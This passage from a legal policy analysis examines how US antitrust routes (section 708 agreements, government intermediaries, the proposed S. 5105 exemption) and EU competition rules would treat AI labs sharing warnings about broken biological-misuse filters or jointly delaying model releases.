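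To qualify, an organization needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Much the same features would help a biological standard survive a challenge under *Allied Tube*. The Forum would struggle to qualify now because six large companies control its board. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned in September could qualify if its founders gave other developers and outside experts enough influence.

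The law protects the organization but not the companies that take part in it. If a lab's employees rigged a vote on a biological test, the lab could still owe treble damages. The organization would lose its protection if it let members use meetings to exchange price information or divide up customers.

The 2004 law is therefore useful for writing a common test of biological uplift, and perhaps a standard format for warnings. It does little for an engineer who has just found a broken filter, because reporting a flaw is not standards work.

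### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection than any of these options, but only if the government organizes the cooperation. A federal agency can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten the national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an agreement to share information about AI-assisted biological attacks would plausibly qualify.

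The agency must announce the meetings, run them and keep a full transcript, and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC may attend. The attorney general must then find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the agreement's purpose with less harm to competition. The agency publishes the agreement, which can last up to five years before it needs renewing.

A company that follows the agreement gets a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including those brought by private plaintiffs. The company has to prove that it followed the agreement, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. This protection is still far better than a business review letter, which offers no defense in a private lawsuit.

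The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the pandemic. It announced a meeting with companies in May 2020, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect that August. Three months was fast for such a formal process, but the delay means the government would need an agreement in place before a biological emergency.

Section 708 is permanent and remains in force, although many of the act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them. FEMA's agreement was subject to the five-year limit, so it was due to end in August 2025.

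A section 708 agreement for AI labs could set out who may receive biological warnings, what the warnings may contain and how quickly the recipients must be able to read them. The labs could then send warnings directly. An agreement might also cover a short joint delay, if the attorney general found that nothing less would work. Section 708 offers the most realistic way to protect such a delay under existing statutes.

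The main obstacle is finding an agency willing to sponsor the agreement. The administration has called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging," so it might not want to organize an agreement on a slowdown, but it might accept one limited to warnings about biological weapons. The labs would also have to let government officials attend their meetings and accept transcripts of the discussions.

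### The exemption for medical countermeasures

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created a narrower exemption for companies that work on medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The Department of Health and Human Services can bring the companies together, which can then submit a written agreement to the attorney general. The attorney general consults the FTC and decides, normally within weeks, whether to exempt the agreement.

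The exemption would not cover a filter on an AI model, because a filter is not a medical product. A lab helping drug companies design a vaccine might be able to use the exemption for that project, but not to warn competitors about how people were misusing its models.

It is unclear whether the exemption is still in force. Congress made it temporary and has extended it more than once, so a company would have to confirm that the latest extension had not expired. Its status matters little for AI labs, because the exemption does not fit their needs.

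### Asking the government together

Lawyers call the protection for joint lobbying *Noerr-Pennington* immunity, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 *Noerr* case, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, partly through groups that only appeared independent. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, despite the railroads' motives and methods.

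In June 2026, AI leaders signed a joint letter calling for controls on DNA synthesis. Such controls could impose costs on DNA companies and slow some orders, but the immunity protects competitors who ask for them. It would also generally cover the discussions needed to write the letter. The signatories did not have to get approval first.

The immunity covers the request but not everything the labs do to support it. Suppose the signatories also agreed to block their AI agents from ordering from any DNA company until Congress passed the controls. The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, had refused to take new court-appointed cases until the local government raised their pay. The Court held that the lawyers were free to lobby for higher pay but that their boycott was illegal per se.

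The immunity also does not protect a sham, in which competitors use a government process only to burden a rival and don't care about the result. The labs should also keep release dates and prices out of their drafting calls, because they can explain why DNA companies should screen their orders without that information.

A joint request can be a good way to get common rules on biological safety, since any resulting law would also bind companies that had not signed the request. It is a slow way to fix a filter, but the labs could use it to ask for a faster channel, such as a section 708 agreement, or for the exemption in S. 5105.

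### Letting the government pass on the warning

Instead of contacting its rivals, a lab can report a flaw to a government body, which then warns the other developers. *DOJ Issues Antitrust Guidance on Competitor Collaboration to Combat COVID-19*, by the law firm McDermott, explains that giving information directly to the government raises no antitrust concern if reasonable measures keep companies from seeing one another's confidential information.

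A lab that warns its rivals through a federal agency faces less antitrust risk, mainly because the competitors do not communicate with each other. The lab makes no promise to its rivals and does not hear how they plan to respond. Federal agencies are not themselves subject to the antitrust laws, and an official can edit the warning before passing it on, as a private intermediary would. If all four labs then repaired their filters in the same week, the government's warning would be an obvious innocent explanation for the timing.

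The medical distributors used a similar arrangement in 2020. When FEMA asked for competitively sensitive information, each distributor promised to make reasonable efforts to send it only to the government. The Justice Department concluded that these separate reports should not raise antitrust concerns. Its lawyers also attended many of the distributors' joint meetings, and the companies had to follow written safeguards when no officials were present.

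The department also described a stronger form of protection. Courts have extended the government's immunity to private companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their conduct and the agency supervises it. In *Byers v. Intuit* (2010), for example, an appeals court protected tax-software companies whose limits on free tax filing were part of an agreement with the Internal Revenue Service. A federal agency with the necessary authority might be able to protect a joint delay in the same way, but an official's encouragement to wait would not be enough.

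A recent executive order already creates an occasion for such reports. According to Just Security, it calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release new frontier models. If reviewers found a serious biological danger in one model, they could tell other developers what to test for without naming the model or giving its release date. Just Security notes that labs might want to give the government longer than 30 days but would worry about losing ground to rivals that did not. Agreeing among themselves on longer reviews would be legally risky because it might amount to a joint delay, but the government could ask each lab separately for more time.

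This route could also get warnings to more developers. The testers in the opening case knew people at only three rivals, whereas a government body could contact every developer with a relevant model, including startups outside the Forum. But it might be less willing to warn a developer in China, even though a flaw there could be just as dangerous.

Passing warnings through government officials has disadvantages. The officials need secure systems, enough expertise to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one, and someone available at night and on weekends. They may soften a warning until it is no longer useful. Labs may hesitate to report their own failures to a government that could regulate them or restrict their models. And if a lab used officials only to carry messages about its launch plans to its rivals, a court could still find an illegal agreement between the labs.

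If a flaw is urgent, a lab could report it to the government and send its rivals a carefully edited technical notice at the same time. Notifying rivals directly would carry slightly more legal risk than reporting only to the government, but the notice would reach their engineers sooner if the agency were slow.

### The routes compared

The table applies to warnings that contain only technical information. A good fit means labs could send a warning within hours once they had made any necessary preparations.

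| Route | Who decides | What the labs file | Time needed | What it protects against | Fit for an urgent biological warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A full description, all agreements and a sample of the information | Target of 60–90 days; usually three to six months | A challenge by the department, unless it changes its mind | Poor for a single warning; good for a system approved in advance |
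| FTC advisory opinion | The commissioners or their staff | A full description of a specific plan | Several months | FTC action; an opinion from the commissioners protects more than one from staff | Poor for a single warning; good for a system approved in advance |
| Research statute | No approval needed | The participants' names and the venture's purpose, within 90 days of signing | No wait | The per se rule and, after filing, treble damages | Good if the labs already have a contract, though a court might not treat warnings as joint research |
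| 2004 standards law | No approval needed | A notification by the standards body | No wait, but writing a standard is slow | The same as the research statute, but only for the body itself | Poor; better for common tests |
| Section 708 agreement | A sponsoring agency and the attorney general | A proposed agreement, developed in supervised meetings | About three months in 2020 | Federal, state and private antitrust claims | Good once an agreement exists |
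| Medical countermeasures exemption | Attorney general | A written agreement | Weeks, after meetings with the health department | Antitrust claims over work on medical products | None, and it may have lapsed |
| Joint request to government | No approval needed | Nothing beyond the request | No wait | Antitrust claims over the request itself | Poor; better for seeking new rules |
| Report to a government body | No approval needed | The report | Hours or days, depending on the agency | No formal immunity, but little basis for claiming that rivals made an agreement | Good if the agency acts quickly |

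## What would the exemption proposed in Congress allow?

S. 5105 would let labs warn one another about biological weapons without asking any official first. It would also let them agree to delay models after notifying the Justice Department. Under section 708, by contrast, a federal agency has to organize such an agreement. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. They took much of its wording from a 2015 law on computer attacks.

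### The 2015 model

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about a cyber threat, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or reduce it, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the agencies' 2014 statement, the act binds courts, so a company can rely on it against a private plaintiff. The act does not allow companies to fix prices, divide markets, boycott anyone, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

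Biological misuse falls outside the act because Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as something that endangers a computer system or the information on it. Someone who gets a model to help with a weapon endangers people, while the lab's computers keep working normally. A lab could argue that a jailbreak defeats a security control, and the act covers methods of doing that. But the act deals with controls that protect computer systems, and a biological filter protects people. Misuse that involves no jailbreak is even further from the definition.

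On December 8, 2026, the act was in force only until December 11, under the latest of a series of short extensions (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It has lapsed several times in the past two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A House bill to fund the government through March 19 would extend the act again.

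If the 2015 act lapsed, it could also cause problems for S. 5105, which uses that act's definitions of "antitrust laws" and of who may take part. A court would probably still apply those definitions, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by copying them into the bill. S. 5105 has no expiry date of its own.

### The risks it covers

The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, covers the potential for AI to cause any of six things:

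- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
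- unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

The biological item applies at every stage from development to release, so a lab could use the bill to warn rivals about a model it has not yet released. Warnings of this kind are the hardest to fit within agency guidance.

The bill does not define "substantially". A plaintiff might cite the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that models give novices little practical help, and the lab would answer with tests of newer models. The lab would have some advantage because the bill requires only a potential for harm. The outcome is less clear if the lab sincerely believed that a model was dangerous but was wrong. The bill focuses on the lab's purpose, so the exemption ought to cover an honest mistake, but a plaintiff could argue that no covered risk existed.

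### Exchanging information and help

The first of the bill's two exemptions protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk, which includes testing for and investigating it. They do not need a contract, a notice to the government or anyone's approval.

Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. A large lab could give a small competitor a working biological filter and lend an engineer to install it.

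The bill's "exclusive" purpose requirement still allows other purposes if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. A lab would probably keep its protection if a ten-page technical warning included one stray commercial remark, but nobody knows how much a court would allow.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. A clean team would very likely meet the controls requirement. A startup whose only filter engineer also plans its launches might find this harder, but a judge could interpret "reasonable" to require less of a small company. A recipient that misuses a warning loses its protection, but the sender apparently keeps its own.

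The first exemption does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the bill as tracking the 2015 act, but that act's similar list also includes customer lists and plans for future competition. Leaving these out makes it easier to share biological-risk information, since a list of suspect accounts is a kind of customer list and a warning about an unreleased model reveals something about a lab's plans. It also means that only the purpose test would keep release dates out of a safety exchange.

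### Delaying or limiting models together

The second exemption has no counterpart in the 2015 act. It protects agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The labs must first notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

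The department does not have to approve the plan or even reply. The bill sets no waiting period, so two labs could file a notice and begin their delay the same day. It also sets no maximum length for a delay.

The ban on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the first exemption. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists both as conduct that "stays illegal" without mentioning this limit. Suppose labs agreed on a high minimum price for advanced biology features to keep casual users away. They could describe this as a limit on use, and the ban would not apply. Their defense would then depend entirely on proving that safety was their exclusive purpose. They would probably lose, because courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

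The summary also states that companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only before a joint delay or limit.

The department must keep these notices from the public and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might explain how a model could help with a weapon. But customers and smaller competitors might never learn that a delay resulted from an agreement. The restriction on use could also stop the department from reporting the danger to officials who could warn other developers.

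### Proving the defense, and stopping the labs

Both exemptions are affirmative defenses, so a lab that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. Judges can rarely decide motives at the start of a case, so a lab might have to hand over years of internal messages before it won. If it won, it would owe no damages. Under the definition in the 2015 act, the defense also covers FTC competition cases and, apparently, state antitrust laws that do not conflict with federal law.

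The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction if the labs fail to prove their defense, or if they prove it but the attorney general shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. In the second case, the labs would have to stop the conduct but apparently would not owe damages, because this exception to the defense applies only to injunctions.

Harm to customers is not a separate ground for stopping a delay that meets the purpose test. An administration that opposed the delay would have to object on security grounds. Most obviously, it could cite the first item on the list of risks and argue that a delay by American labs would let China develop and deploy a more threatening system.

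### Three cases under the bill

#### A warning about a filter

In the opening case, the first exemption would clearly cover the description of the flaw in the testers' original message. It would probably also cover the date of the fix, since the date is a small part of the message and rivals can use it to work out how long attackers will be able to use the flaw, but a careful lawyer would still delete the date.

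The question about holding back models falls under the second exemption. The labs have to file a notice before they delay a model, but the bill does not clearly require one before they discuss a delay. If the rivals refused to delay, no one would file a notice, and a plaintiff could argue that the conversation was not protected. The labs could reply that the first exemption protects any good-faith exchange about reducing a covered risk. The testers' lawyers would be wise to keep the question out of the warning and to prepare a notice before anyone raises it.

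A warning that shares only the flaw is very probably lawful now, so the bill would mainly change how lawyers review it. They currently have to consider the market and guess how a judge would see the warning. Under the bill, they could check it against a few conditions.

#### A shared list of suspect accounts

Labs could exchange the list itself, because investigating a covered risk is a permitted purpose. Each lab would then check its own records and decide whom to ban.

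An agreement to ban everyone on the list might count as "boycotting", which the bill does not define. In that case the first exemption would not protect it. The agreement would not automatically be illegal, since a court would apply ordinary antitrust law and might well use the rule of reason after *Northwest*.

The labs might be able to protect a joint ban under the second exemption instead. A joint ban limits who may use a model, so they could file a notice describing it as a limit on use, and the exclusion for boycotts does not apply to that exemption. This reading follows the bill's wording but is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' summary, in which they say that boycotts stay illegal, so labs should not rely on it. If the sponsors want labs to be able to refuse suspected bioweapon developers together, they should write that into the bill and give anyone banned a way to appeal.

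If labs added an American startup to the list because they suspected it of copying their models, the exemption would cover them only if the copying created one of the listed dangers or served one of the four countries. S. 5105 also covers only antitrust claims, so a scientist wrongly placed on the list could still sue for defamation or under privacy law. The 2015 act protects companies from some other kinds of lawsuits when they share cyber-threat information.

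#### A joint three-month delay

Suppose the two labs whose models give serious biological uplift agree to withhold both models for three months. They file a notice specifying the danger, the models and the period, and then begin the pause. Subscribers later sue for treble damages.

S. 5105 would make evidence of how dangerous the models were central to the case, whereas a court applying *Professional Engineers* might refuse to hear it. The labs would produce their test results and their schedule for repairing the filters. The subscribers would look for a message from a sales manager welcoming the extra time, or for signs that the delay continued after the filters passed their tests.

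A lab could expect to benefit commercially from the delay and still have safety as its purpose, though the expected benefit and the purpose are hard to separate in practice. The bill does not require the narrowest possible restriction, but an unnecessarily broad one suggests a motive other than safety.

### Latta's June amendment

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had proposed a similar exemption a month earlier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His proposal covers nearly the same risks, including biological weapons, and places the same burden of proof on the companies. It differs from S. 5105 mainly in how it treats delays and how much power it gives the government.

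| | Latta amendment, June 2026 | S. 5105, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Exchanging information or help to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating a delay or agreeing to one |
| Who receives the notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| What must be almost entirely for safety | The use of the information or help | The action itself |
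| Who can seek an injunction | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| When the government can defeat the exemption | When either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct | When the labs fail to prove their defense or, for injunctions only, when the delay would probably increase the risks |

Latta's wording protects labs that share information to plan a delay, but it does not plainly protect their agreement to carry it out. This gap is serious because a plaintiff could accept that the planning was lawful and sue over the delay itself.

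The June version also made the exemption much less dependable. If the FTC decided that a delay was unreasonably anticompetitive, the labs would apparently lose their protection, perhaps even against private plaintiffs. That would be a strong check on abuse, but labs that had relied on the exemption under one set of officials could lose it under the next, a problem they already have with agency guidance. S. 5105 lets a court decide, and removes almost all of the government's power to object on competition grounds. A better rule might let the government stop a delay that harms competition too much, without exposing the labs to damages for the time they followed the rules.

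### The defense bill, and where the exemption stands

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so members try to attach other proposals to it. Latta's amendment appears to have been meant for the House version. On July 13, Schiff and Banks filed one for the Senate version. It has the same protection for planning a delay as Latta's, but with notice only to the attorney general. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among 108 amendments that senators filed that day. The Senate ordered all of them "to lie on the table", which means they were on file and could be considered later.

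In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The House produced a new text on December 8, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether that text kept the exemption, so a lab's lawyers should check the final act.

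The Senate sent the separate bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*), and the House sent an identically titled bill, H.R. 9914, to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*). Neither committee appears to have held a hearing or a vote by early December. Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, lead the House bill, with seven cosponsors from both parties. Both bills die if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to start again with a Senate that Democrats are about to control, as Matishak notes.

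### The case for the bill

The sponsors mostly present the bill as a defense against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes it as a way to fight espionage. The sponsors' main example is distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from another company's model. According to the summary from Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

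Distillation could make a biological ability that one lab had carefully restricted available to anyone. A developer that distills a model does not reliably copy its safeguards along with its abilities, and if the developer then releases the weights, nobody can add an outside filter to every copy.

Schnabel and Crane, of the Law Reform Institute, make the fullest case for the bill in Just Security. They describe a collective-action problem in which each lab wants more time to test and protect its models but fears falling behind if it takes that time alone. For example, a lab could delay distillation by limiting a new model to trusted partners, but it gains little if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone. The labs would have to limit access together, and a court might treat that as an output restriction.

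They concede that the 2015 act may not have greatly changed what antitrust law permitted, and argue that its main benefit was certainty. This is a good argument for the first exemption in S. 5105, because sharing a technical warning is probably lawful already. It is a much weaker argument for the second, which would permit agreements that a court would probably condemn today. The 2015 act never covered delays, so it gave labs and their customers no experience with such an exemption.

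Schnabel and Crane, who advised the sponsors, also think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a real deterrent, because a lab that used safety as a pretext would risk treble damages if it couldn't convince a court that its purpose was safety.

Google is the only frontier lab among the 14 organizations that Schiff's office lists as endorsing the bill. The others include AI safety groups, software trade associations and a health-sector body for sharing security information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that once labs can coordinate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse would be useful even if legal risk was never a very good reason for silence.

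### Objections to the text

The second exemption in S. 5105 goes well beyond biological weapons. Labs could use it to slow the development of AI that improves itself, if they could show a substantial risk of one of the other listed dangers. This opens the bill to some of the suspicion that FTC chairman Ferguson has expressed about the companies' motives. His criticism, like much of the public criticism, concerns a broad exemption for slowing AI development, not this bill's wording.

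Schnabel and Crane rely mainly on the threat of lawsuits to discourage abuse, but customers are unlikely to sue over a secret agreement. The department could disclose that labs had agreed to a delay, which models it affected and when it was expected to end, while keeping the details of the danger secret. Labs might object that even this would tell attackers where to look, so the department could postpone disclosure until the filters were fixed.

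The lack of a time limit is harder to defend. A delay to repair a biological filter should have a deadline, and labs that need longer could file again with new evidence. The sponsors could also have notices sent to the FTC and require the labs to consult a government body that understands biology, since antitrust lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Smaller developers may benefit less than the sponsors suggest. They could use the exemption themselves, but the bill gives them no right to receive a warning or join an agreement. Three large labs could share everything they learned about biological misuse with each other without warning a startup whose model had the same flaw as theirs. Excluding the startup might suggest that the labs had another purpose, but the bill does not treat exclusion as a problem in itself.

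Labs may also find S. 5105 too weak. A plaintiff can challenge a lab's motives even when the lab shared only a technical warning, so the bill won't relieve a lawyer's worries about discovery. Congress could presume good faith for purely technical warnings about biological misuse and still require labs to prove it for delays.

Congress could also pass the two exemptions separately. The information clause resembles a law that companies have used for a decade, and it would help with the warnings that labs most often need to send. The delay clause would change antitrust law much more, and while both are in one bill, the dispute over it can hold up the information clause.

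## Do European rules leave more room?

S. 5105 would protect labs only from US antitrust claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their models in Europe, and European Union competition law applies to an agreement that companies carry out there, even if they made it in California. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. A business review letter would not bind the Commission either, so a lab with American clearance would still need legal advice on EU law.

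EU law lets labs defend an agreement by pointing to its benefits more openly than US law does, but it treats private disclosures about future products more harshly.

### Object, effect and the four conditions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object, such as price-fixing, is harmful enough by nature that the Commission need not prove its effects. For other agreements, it must show actual or likely harm. The article's examples include agreements to limit production or "technical development", which could cover a joint delay by two labs.

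Good motives do not take an agreement out of the first category. Ireland's main beef processors had too many plants, and a government-backed task force favored closing some. The processors agreed to cut capacity by about a quarter, and those that stayed in business would pay those that left. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object even if the processors were only trying to rescue their industry.

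A US court applying the per se rule would have stopped there. In Europe, companies can still defend even a restriction by object if they prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
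4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The best precedent for the labs is an agreement to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. The manufacturers and importers involved had more than 90% of European sales. The Commission accepted that the agreement reduced choice and would raise some prices, but approved it in a decision published in 2000. It calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times that cost.

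An agreement not to sell models with weak biological filters would be similar in structure to the manufacturers' agreement to stop selling inefficient washing machines. In the US, *Professional Engineers* might keep a court from considering the safety benefit at all. The comparison with washing machines is weaker on the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, because the buyer of an efficient machine saves money, while a biologist using a model with a stricter filter mostly gets more refusals.

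### What the 2023 guidelines allow

In 2023 the European Commission published new guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors). They do not bind the EU's courts, but they cover much of what the American agencies have left open since 2024.

#### Information exchange

Under the guidelines, an exchange of competitively sensitive information can itself be a restriction by object if it removes uncertainty about what competitors will do. The Commission's examples include future prices, production capacity and the features of future products that matter to consumers. Test scores for an unreleased model could be in the last group. An American court would usually apply the rule of reason to a standalone exchange of such scores, so this is one kind of information that is riskier to share in Europe.

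Under EU law, a single message can be enough to establish collusion, because a company that receives a rival's sensitive plans and stays in the market is presumed to take them into account. The recipient can rebut this presumption by promptly and clearly objecting or by reporting the message to the authorities. The lab that told its rivals about a six-week delay would find it much harder in Europe to argue that a one-way disclosure is not an agreement, and the three rivals that received the message without complaint would also risk liability.

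Sharing a description of the broken filter should raise little concern under competition law, because it does not reveal how any lab will compete. The guidelines also recommend precautions such as clean teams and independent intermediaries.

#### Standards and joint research

A technical standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and the standard is available on fair terms. A recommended test of biological uplift could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a binding minimum level of refusals could not, because developers would have to comply with it.

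Joint research has its own exemption, set out in a 2023 regulation. Felstead quotes the regulation, in which the Commission expects consumers to benefit from improved products and "a quicker launch". Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the leading labs would probably exceed. The exemption also excludes most agreements to limit output. Labs above the threshold can still work together on filters, but they have to assess the project's legality themselves.

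#### Sustainability agreements

The guidelines' chapter on sustainability is more promising for a binding minimum. Its open-ended definition of sustainability covers human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment. Preventing a pandemic might fit, though the Commission has not addressed the point.

If it does fit, companies can agree on a binding standard within a soft safe harbor. All interested competitors must be able to take part, but none can be forced to. Participants must remain free to exceed the standard, must not exchange unnecessary sensitive information, and must give outsiders fair access to the result. The standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

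The last condition would be the problem, because the leading labs are too large for the 20% limit and would have to show that their minimum did not make models significantly worse. A filter that wrongly blocked many vaccine researchers would fail that test, but a precise one might pass, so labs have a legal reason to work on precision before agreeing on a minimum.

The chapter also covers agreements whose only purpose is to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention is probably too general for labs to rely on in defending an agreed filter. It prohibits states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but it does not specify which questions an AI model may answer.

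### Would preventing a pandemic benefit consumers?

Outside a safe harbor, the labs would have to prove all four conditions. Under the second, the Commission requires that the customers harmed by the restriction receive enough of the benefit to compensate them, so a large total benefit to humanity is not enough by itself.

The guidelines accept "collective benefits", which customers share with the rest of society. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe the cleaner air. But a shopper in Europe who buys sustainably grown cotton may benefit little from reduced water use in the distant country where it grew. Pandemic prevention is an even stronger case than cleaner fuel, because practically every customer of an AI lab could catch the disease.

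The labs would then have to show that the benefit was large enough. As an invented example, suppose a three-month delay costs each subscriber €15, and a pandemic would cost the average subscriber €30,000, including the risk of death. The delay would compensate subscribers only if it reduced the chance of a pandemic by at least 15 / 30,000, or one in 2,000. The labs would need evidence of a reduction that large, which is a lot to attribute to a single delay by two companies, particularly if a third sells a comparable model. A warning about a filter costs subscribers almost nothing, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it.

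The other conditions also leave some room for a delay. The Commission accepts that companies may need an agreement when the first to act would lose business to less responsible rivals. It also accepts that an agreement may eliminate competition for a limited period if competition recovers fully afterward. Two labs might use both points to defend a short delay with a fixed end. They would still have to explain why they could not repair their filters while selling the models with the dangerous biology features switched off.

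No lab appears to have tested any of this. A careful lawyer would consider Article 101(3) a credible defense to a joint delay, but would hesitate to let a client rely on it when the fine could reach 10% of revenue.

### The car emissions decision

The European case that should worry safety engineers most began with legitimate technical meetings. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (VW, Audi and Porsche) met regularly to discuss how to clean diesel exhaust. Their systems injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. How well this worked depended partly on how much AdBlue the system used. A carmaker that wanted cleaner exhaust could fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often, but either choice had a commercial cost.

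According to the Commission, the companies agreed from 2009 to 2014 on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills and the average amount of AdBlue they expected it to use. They also exchanged sensitive information about these choices. Each company therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission found that their technical cooperation had become an illegal agreement to limit technical development. It was a restriction by object, even though the cars may all have met the legal standard and nobody fixed a price.

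In July 2021 the Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Labs should not expect the same discount now that the decision exists. All the companies admitted their part and settled, so no court reviewed the Commission's theory.

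The case resembles the Justice Department's 1969 suit against American carmakers, but the Commission went further by telling the companies which parts of their work had raised no concern. The table lists the Commission's answers beside the closest equivalents for biological safeguards, though these equivalents are inferences.

| What the carmakers did | The Commission's view | Closest equivalent for labs |
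|---|---|---|
| Standardized the opening through which drivers fill the tank | No concern | A common format for warnings |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | No concern | Quality standards for biological test questions |
| Jointly developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | No concern | Shared filter software that each lab can improve and adjust |
| Agreed on tank sizes and refill distances | Illegal | An agreed limit on how strict or precise filters will be |
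| Exchanged sensitive plans about those features | Illegal | Telling rivals how well the next filter will perform |

Labs are unlikely to say they want worse safeguards, but they could commit the same offense less deliberately. Suppose engineers at four labs discuss what refusal rate is realistic, and all settle on 90%. If one lab could have reached 98% but stops at 90% because it knows the others will, the public is less safe and the agreement looks much like the carmakers'.

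Labs can reduce this risk by stating in writing that any common level is a minimum that every lab may exceed, and by keeping their plans to exceed it private. The decision gives them no reason to hide a flaw, such as a broken filter, from one another, and they can still share the repair because it helps each lab do better.

### Two messages from Brussels

Within two days in September 2026, EU leaders seemed to encourage an AI slowdown and then defend competition. On September 16, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

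The next day Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, spoke about AI at a conference in New York. She argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, and raised the need to regulate them, according to Law360. An excerpt from the speech in the European Commission's *Newsroom* describes a focus on stopping big technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". MLex (2026) had already reported in June that Ribera believed AI was helping to concentrate economic and informational power in very few hands.

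The two positions are compatible if officials rather than companies set the pace. Judging by Ribera's remarks, though, the competition department is unlikely to welcome a private agreement to delay. Her remarks are much less informative about an exchange of warnings, which leaves the labs competing. An invitation from von der Leyen would not protect what the labs later agreed among themselves, as the Irish processors learned.

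Europe's own developers would probably object too. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that Mistral, the leading European AI company, and others accused American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. Any of these European developers could complain to the Commission. To avoid such a complaint, a lab could start by sending Mistral the same biological warnings it sends everyone else.

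### Can labs ask the Commission first?

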